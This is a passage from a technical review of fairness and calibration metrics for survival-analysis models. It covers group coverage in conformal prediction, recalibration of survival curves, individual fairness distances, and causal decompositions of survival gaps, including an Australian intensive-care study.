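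Two groups can also have equal coverage when the intervals miss different kinds of people in each. Suppose the intervals miss a random 10% of group A, but in group B they miss exactly the 10% who die in the first year. Coverage is 90% in both groups, but the intervals are wrong for the members of B who most need a warning. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) gives the example of women with low incomes, and proposes comparing the groups' coverage among people with similar outcomes. This is a version of separation, so it has the usual problem with survival data that censored people's outcomes are unknown.

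When groups overlap, a person can belong to several with different interval widths. Using the widest interval is safe but covers more people than intended. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) offers two alternatives. One adds an adjustment for each group a person belongs to and fits all the adjustments together. The other repeatedly finds a combination of group and interval threshold with the wrong coverage and corrects it, which also rules out the mix of infinite and empty intervals. On census data from the ten largest US states, with groups based on race and gender, both methods came closer to the target coverage in each group than using the widest interval or ignoring groups. Both ran in a few seconds on tens of thousands of people.

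Guaranteeing coverage for many groups makes prediction sets much larger when data are scarce. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) reports the average number of labels per set, the classification equivalent of interval width. With 200 samples, the sets for people under 18 averaged 2.9 labels when the method ignored groups and 6.0 when it guaranteed coverage for every group. With 2,000 samples, the averages were 1.4 and 1.7.

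Checking an interval tests only two percentiles of a distribution. Checking whether the histogram of U is flat tests all of them, because the histogram is flat if outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile 10% of the time, below the 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on.

### Repairing survival curves

Qi and colleagues use this connection to recalibrate survival curves after training. Their method, CiPOT, computes U for people outside the training data. If a third of the values are below 0.28, the method relabels a predicted survival of 28% as 33%, and it adjusts other levels in the same way. For censored people, it uses evenly spaced values below the predicted survival at the censoring time. The same relabeling applies to everyone, so the ranking of patients by predicted survival at any given time does not change.

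They tested it with seven models on 15 datasets. Overall calibration improved in 95 of 104 comparisons, 50 of them statistically significant. To look for badly served groups, they used part of the test data to find the worst-calibrated region of the feature space that contained at least a third of the people. They then measured calibration in that region on the rest of the test data. Calibration there improved in 64 of 69 comparisons, 29 of them significant.

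These regions need not correspond to any social group, and applying the same relabeling to everyone can't fix opposite errors in different groups. If a model is too pessimistic for men and too optimistic for women, the overall histogram may already be flat, and CiPOT would then change nothing. Qi and colleagues prove that calibration holds within groups as the data grow, but their proof assumes that the original model converges to the true curves, which would make it calibrated even without CiPOT. Relabeling each group separately would correct opposite errors if each group had enough people.

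Becker (2021) had already adapted the 2018 algorithm to survival curves in a Munich master's thesis, *Multicalibration in Survival Analysis*. The adapted algorithm starts from a trained model and compares predicted with observed survival at many time points, weighting people to correct for censoring. It then fits a simple regression to find features that predict the errors. If it finds any, it multiplies the affected curves, or parts of them, by a correction factor and flattens any stretch where a corrected curve would rise.

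Becker measured the integrated Brier score (lower is better), averaged over four subgroups defined by sex and either race or age, and also for everyone together:

| Dataset | Cox, subgroups | Cox, everyone | Forest, subgroups | Forest, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.210 to 0.166 | 0.222 to 0.176 | 0.144 to 0.151 | 0.154 to 0.160 |
| FLChain | 0.193 to 0.141 | 0.179 to 0.132 | 0.101 to 0.107 | 0.096 to 0.102 |
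| Kidney transplants | 0.161 to 0.154 | 0.148 to 0.144 | 0.147 to 0.163 | 0.131 to 0.146 |
| SUPPORT | 0.284 to 0.201 | 0.281 to 0.201 | 0.168 to 0.171 | 0.167 to 0.171 |

On every dataset, the Cox model improved and the random forest got slightly worse. Becker suspects that the forest got worse because the algorithm overfitted the small dataset used for the corrections. The Cox scores improved about as much for the whole population as for the average subgroup, which suggests that the algorithm mostly repaired curves that were poor for everyone. The unrepaired forest also scored better than the repaired Cox model on every dataset, so switching to the forest would have helped the subgroups more than repairing the Cox model did. Concordance fell in seven of the eight cases.

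### How large a group must be

The kidney transplant data cover 863 patients, and the smallest subgroup makes up 6.8% of them. Becker tested on a fifth of the data, which leaves about 12 people from that subgroup. Since 84% of all patients are censored, only about two of the 12 would have a recorded death, which is too few to judge a survival curve. Qi and colleagues had the same problem and left out the five datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, because the region they had found sometimes contained nobody in the rest of the test data.

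Zhao and colleagues checked only named groups with at least 150 members, but even 150 people is a small sample. If true ten-year survival in a group of that size is 80%, the observed share will usually be between 74% and 86%, even without censoring. A check could easily miss an error of six points, the difference in the parity example. Combining attributes quickly makes groups smaller. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 combinations, or about ten people per combination on average in a dataset of 10,000.

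Theoretical guarantees have the same gap. Deng and colleagues' coverage guarantee limits the product of a group's coverage error and its share of the population. With a limit of 0.01, coverage can be off by at most two percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but by as much as 50 for a group that makes up 2%.

Suttaket and Kok suggest measuring each group's error relative to the statistical uncertainty of its Kaplan–Meier curve, and allowing up to 1.96 standard errors. This is statistically reasonable, but it gives the smallest groups the loosest limits. Suppose observed ten-year survival is 80% in a group of 150 people and 86% in a much larger group. A model that predicts 86% for both would satisfy parity at ten years and also pass the calibration check at that point.

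## 2012 to 2026: when a difference between predicted distributions is justified

Parity metrics count every difference between groups, whether it comes from faulty records or from old people dying sooner than young people. Where actual survival differs between groups, removing the difference from the predictions makes them wrong for at least one group. An auditor therefore needs a way to judge whether a difference has an acceptable reason. Researchers have tried to do this by comparing similar people and by tracing what causes the difference.

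### Similar people, similar distributions

The idea of comparing similar people is older than any fairness metric for survival models. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, a paper presented at a conference in 2012, consider a classifier that gives each person x a distribution M(x) over possible outcomes. They call it fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people. Here d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and D measures how much their distributions differ. This is the Lipschitz condition behind the individual metric of 2020, applied to distributions instead of hazard multipliers.

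One choice for D is the total variation distance,

D = ½ · Σ |p_a − q_a|,

where p_a and q_a are the two people's probabilities of outcome a. It is the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes. For patients P and Q, the probabilities are:

| Event in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3–5 | Years 6–10 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 20% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 62% |
| Patient Q | 3% | 5% | 22% | 35% | 35% |

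The distance is 0.44, so these predictions are fair only if P and Q differ by at least 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance depends on how finely the model divides time. It is 0.17 with three periods (year one, years two to five, and later) and zero with two (before and after year five).

Giving everyone the same distribution always satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

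In their setting, the classifier draws an outcome at random from the distribution M(x), such as which credit card advertisement a person sees, and any later step that uses only the drawn outcome still satisfies the condition. A survival curve, by contrast, is a forecast, and nobody draws a treatment from it. A program that helps everyone with predicted five-year survival below 30% accepts a patient at 29.9% and turns away one at 30.1%, even if their curves are nearly identical. Meeting the condition for predictions therefore doesn't guarantee that decisions based on a cut-off will meet it.

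It also limits differences between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the members of two groups can be paired so that d averages 0.05 within pairs, the groups' average distributions differ by at most 0.05 in total variation. The groups' average survival curves are therefore never more than five percentage points apart. The two-level distance between the groups' collections of curves has the same limit if total variation is the inner distance, because pairing the people also pairs their curves.

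The condition allows large differences in predictions when the groups are far apart. An old and a young patient differ in a way that matters for mortality, so their predictions may differ too, which answers Hu and Chen's objection about age. But a lender could abuse this freedom. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, most members of a minority have low credit scores, so a lender can treat similar people alike and still drive nearly all of the minority away by showing a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score.

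### A shift of one month

The choice of D can decide whether a pair of predictions passes. Suppose two patients' predicted event times are spread evenly over windows of the same length, but one window starts a month later:

| Length of each window | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1 month |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 1 month |
| 10 years | 0.008 | 1 month |

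If the total variation limit is 0.1, the pair of patients fails only when the windows are one month long. Whatever the window length, the pair passes with a Wasserstein limit of two months and fails with a limit of two weeks.

Total variation makes sense if the exact month matters, for instance because a benefit expires at the end of it, while the Wasserstein distance is better suited to cases where a month's delay matters little. Total variation is also at least as strict on a common scale, because over a fixed horizon, the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the horizon is at most the total variation distance.

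Dwork and colleagues suggest another distance, the largest logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities for the same outcome, which is sensitive to differences in rare outcomes. Risks of 1% and 3% are only 0.02 apart in total variation but 1.10 apart on this measure. The distance is infinite for all three pairs in the table, because each window includes times that the other excludes.

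Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, found the same disagreement in real data on loan applicants. Two models gave narrow distributions of predicted credit risk, slightly shifted from each other. With a limit of 0.1, the distributions counted as different by total variation (0.43) but not by a version of the Wasserstein distance (0.04).

### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues want the measure d to be public and open to revision. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organization proposing it, and companies then building any model they like within its limits. They admit that justifying such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

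Machine learning can help construct d within a group, but comparisons between groups may need human judgment because the same record can mean different things. Low spending on health care may reflect good health in one group and poor access in another. Dwork and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of people and estimating d for the rest. Judging every pair would be impractical, since 1,000 patients form almost 500,000 pairs.

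They also consider deliberately adjusting the similarity measure d. If one group has had fewer opportunities, its strongest members could count as similar to the other group's strongest members, even if their records look weaker. This adjustment builds a contested judgment into the measure, but people can at least see it there.

Applied work mostly skips the panel and uses a distance between recorded features. An example for whole survival curves comes from Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*. They compare each person's curve with S̄(t), a weighted average of the curves of people with similar features, and compute

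∫ (S(t|x) − S̄(t))² dt

from zero to the end of follow-up. Closer neighbors get more weight, and people beyond a chosen distance get none. Because the gap is squared, a difference of 20 percentage points for one year counts as much as one of 10 points for four years.

Every person gets a score, so an auditor can look up whose prediction is out of line, which is often unclear when comparing pairs. If all pairs of neighbors satisfy the Lipschitz condition, everyone's score is low, but low scores don't guarantee that all pairs satisfy it. For example, a patient with 70% predicted survival at a given time scores zero at that time if their two neighbors are equally close and have predictions of 50% and 90%, even though both predictions are 20 percentage points away from the patient's.

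Each person also counts as their own neighbor, with the highest weight. If the patient at 70% has a single neighbor with identical features and a prediction of 50%, the average is 60% and the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Someone with no other neighbors scores zero. Zhao and Ng therefore report separately how many people have neighbors, which matters because patients with unusual records are the most likely to have none. A person's score also changes when other people join or leave the dataset.

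Zhao and Ng used the score as a training penalty on the FLChain data, the 481 heart attack patients and the ROSSI data on released prisoners. Stronger penalties generally reduced the share of people with high scores, and they also reduced the direct differences between neighbors, which cannot cancel out. The loss of accuracy varied between datasets, and the results were least consistent on the two small ones.

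### Comparing rankings when some outcomes are censored

Features and predictions have different units, so someone has to decide how much predictions may differ for a given difference in features. *Censored Fairness through Awareness* (Zhang, Hernandez-Boussard and Weiss, 2023) avoids this decision by comparing rankings. For each person, it ranks everyone else by similarity, once using features and once using predictions, and scores how well the tops of the two lists agree. *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) takes the same approach.

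They added a penalty for disagreement to DeepSurv, the neural Cox model, and scored the ten most similar people for each person:

| Dataset | Agreement, DeepSurv | Agreement, with penalty | Concordance, DeepSurv | Concordance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSSI | 31.4% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| COMPAS | 74.2% | 86.8% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| KKBOX | 43.5% | 69.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% |

Agreement rose a lot with little loss of concordance, though the penalty targets nearly the same thing the score measures. Multiplying every hazard multiplier by ten leaves the score unchanged, which fixes a weakness of the 2020 metrics. But rankings don't reflect the size of differences, so two nearly identical patients can have very different multipliers without lowering the score, as long as everyone else's are even further away.

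The method still needs a measure of similarity between people, for which the experiments use Euclidean distance over scaled features. It compares hazard multipliers, so extending it to models like DeepHit would require a distance between curves, such as the area between them.

Censoring enters through the similarity between two people's predictions,

1 / (1 + (1 − C_i + C_j) · |m_i − m_j|),

where m is the hazard multiplier and C_i is the share of comparisons involving person i that the model orders correctly. Zhang and colleagues intend this to lower the similarity when the model serves one person better than the other. As printed, the formula does so only if person j is better served. If person i is, the similarity goes up. Because C depends on observed event times, the metric also needs follow-up data, as the censoring metrics of Rahman and Purushotham do.

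### Direct, indirect and spurious pathways

Even a good similarity measure doesn't explain why two groups differ. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, divides a difference in survival between groups into three parts:

- The direct part does not pass through any recorded variable. Worse treatment of equally ill patients would be an example.
- The indirect part passes through things that group membership influences, such as how ill people are when they reach the hospital.
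- The spurious part comes from things that are related to group membership but not caused by it, such as age.

To separate the parts, one changes group A into group B one pathway at a time. In an invented example, this gives:

| Group label | Severity of illness | Ages | One-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | as in A | as in A | 90% |
| B | as in A | as in A | 89% |
| B | as in B | as in A | 92% |
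| B | as in B | as in B | 90% |

The groups have the same survival rate, but the direct part is −1 percentage point, the indirect part is +3 and the spurious part is −2. Group A arrives more seriously ill, which lowers its survival rate by three points, and the other two pathways happen to offset this. If the variables interact, changing them in a different order can change the size of each part.

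Each row of the table is an average,

Σ S(t | a, z, w) · P(w | b, z) · P(z | c),

taken over all ages z and severities w. Here a, b and c are the groups in the first three columns.

The decomposition doesn't determine which parts are acceptable. A doctor making a prognosis needs to take severity into account, whatever its cause, but a health ministry may consider the same three points unjust if they result from poor access to care.

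### Survival after intensive care

Plečko's method has four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the causal assumptions. Among people with the same group, age and severity, the event time must be independent of the censoring time. Group and age may share hidden causes, but no hidden cause may link group with severity, or any of the recorded variables with survival.
2. Estimate the survival curve for each combination of group, age and severity from the censored data.
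3. Choose a number that can be computed from that curve, such as survival at 50 days. Because it depends only on the recorded variables, it can replace the event time in the diagram. Plečko proves this as the Causal Reduction Theorem.
4. Estimate the three parts at each time, with a method that can tolerate errors in some of the models it relies on.

Plečko applied this to 249,958 intensive care patients at 181 Australian hospitals, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. The confounders were age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The variables on the indirect pathway included the diagnosis, the predicted risk of death and whether the admission was planned.

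Survival was higher among non-Indigenous patients, and the gap widened over the first three weeks. It then shrank, and after day 80 the 95% confidence interval included zero. By day 180, the estimate slightly favored Indigenous patients. A parity check at day 180 would have found almost no difference, even though the decomposition shows large effects in opposite directions. Illness on admission lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost three percentage points after day 50, a large effect given that fewer than 10% of all patients died, and the effect kept growing until day 180. The direct pathway raised their survival, as did the spurious pathway, the latter probably because they were younger on average.

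The direct part is the hardest to interpret because it includes every cause missing from the data. Plečko names genetic variation and remoteness as possible hidden causes that would violate the assumptions. The data also cover only people who reached intensive care, so a difference in whom doctors admit could look like a direct effect.

Deaths were censored only by the date the data were extracted, so censoring was not a serious concern for them. It is a problem for readmission to intensive care, the study's other outcome, because patients who die can't be readmitted, and death and readmission probably share causes such as frailty. Plečko assumed a mathematical form for the link between time to death and time to readmission, and repeated the analysis with weak, medium and strong links. More complicated illness raised the burden of readmission for Indigenous patients, but the direct part was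 too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

### Applying the decomposition to predictions

Plečko's study measures disparities in outcomes and uses a survival model only to estimate how long patients in each group live. No one appears to have applied its method yet to explain why a particular model predicts different survival for different groups, which is what an auditor wants to know.

The third step makes this fairly easy. A trained model's predicted survival at 50 days is already a known function of a person's features, so the auditor can put it directly into the diagram and doesn't need the second step, event times or the assumption about censoring. The auditor still has to sort the model's features into confounders and variables on the indirect pathway, estimate how they are distributed in each group, and assume that no hidden cause links group membership with the variables on the indirect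 pathway. If the model doesn't use group membership, the direct part is zero by construction, and any proxy for group membership counts toward one of the other parts.

Applying the method to both outcomes and predictions would be even more useful. If illness on admission accounts for three percentage points of the difference in actual survival but six points of the difference in predicted survival, the model exaggerates that pathway's contribution.

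When applied to survival probabilities, the decomposition explains differences between average curves but misses differences in the mix of individual curves. However, the theorem applies to any number computed from a curve. For example, one could assign 1 to each curve with five-year survival below 30% and 0 to the rest, then decompose the difference in how many people a program using that cutoff would select.

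### Parity among people with the same hidden trait

Counterfactual fairness is a stricter causal requirement, under which a person's prediction must be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study it for models that predict one number in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their main example, a student's underlying ability V is independent of gender. Ability and gender both influence coursework, which influences grades.

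They prove that counterfactual fairness in this setting is the same as demographic parity among people with equal V. Their method therefore applies the barycenter adjustment of Chzhen and colleagues separately at each level of ability, which in practice means within intervals of V. The guaranteed upper bound on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people.

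The method needs a way to recover V from the features, and the results depend heavily on how one does this. Generali Lince and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of US law students and compared Black and white students. They estimated V with either a causal model or a neural network. The table shows the results relative to the original predictions:

| How V was estimated | Prediction error | Difference at equal V | Overall difference |
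|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

Both differences are squared Wasserstein distances. With the neural network's V, 77% of the overall difference remained. If V were independent of race, parity at every level of V would imply parity overall. The neural network's V therefore probably still contains information about race, and the adjustment preserves the differences that this V appears to explain.

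This also shows that, under its own assumptions, the method never accepts an overall difference between groups. Accepting one would require a trait that may differ between groups, such as age, and a reason to treat it as legitimate.

Extending the method to survival curves would require each group to have the same mix of curves at every level of V. Curves that cross have no single ranking, so one would have to pair whole curves within each level, as the post-processing method for models with several outputs does. The partial version that Generali Lince and colleagues propose, which combines the original and adjusted predictions, would also work for curves.

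The main obstacle would be getting enough data. With ten levels of V and two equally large groups, 2,000 patients would provide only about 100 curves per level in each group, and collections of curves are harder to estimate than collections of single numbers. It is also unclear what V would be for survival. Underlying frailty is a natural candidate, but one would have to infer it from health records that may reflect unequal access to care.

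### When the diagram is uncertain

The main objection to causal metrics is that nobody knows the right causal diagram. In Plečko's study, the socioeconomic status of a patient's postcode counts as a confounder, which assumes that being Indigenous doesn't influence it. Someone who thinks discrimination affects where people live and what they earn would put postcode status on the indirect pathway instead. The total difference in survival would stay the same, but part of it would be reclassified from spurious to indirect.

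Álvarez shows how much a single arrow can matter. Two models of German credit data used the same diagram, except that only one had a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. On 300 test applicants, the results were:

| Direct arrow | Women accepted | Men accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.0% | 83.3% | −59.4 points |
| No | 43.8% | 60.8% | −17.0 points |

The models reached different decisions for 65 applicants, or 21.7%. Their AUCs were 0.563 and 0.555, too close to choose between them on accuracy. But both models were barely better than guessing, and the cut-off of 0.70 equaled the overall share of good credit risks, so many predictions probably lay close to the cut-off, where small shifts reverse decisions. The experiment also compares two models that make different predictions, so it doesn't show how much two diagrams would disagree about the same model.

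Álvarez argues against merging competing diagrams into one before drawing conclusions, and instead measures how much their conclusions differ. An auditor could also run Plečko's decomposition under each diagram. If illness on admission lowers Indigenous patients' survival under every diagram, the finding doesn't depend on where postcode status is placed. If the sign of the effect changes between diagrams, the people involved at least know which arrow they disagree about. Parity metrics don't need a diagram, but using parity as a target assumes that no pathway justifies a difference.

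Hidden causes are harder to deal with than disputed arrows in a causal diagram, because trying several diagrams helps only if the relevant variables are in the data. The variables Plečko used did not include remoteness. Plečko does not give a method for testing how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the results, and leaves this to future work.
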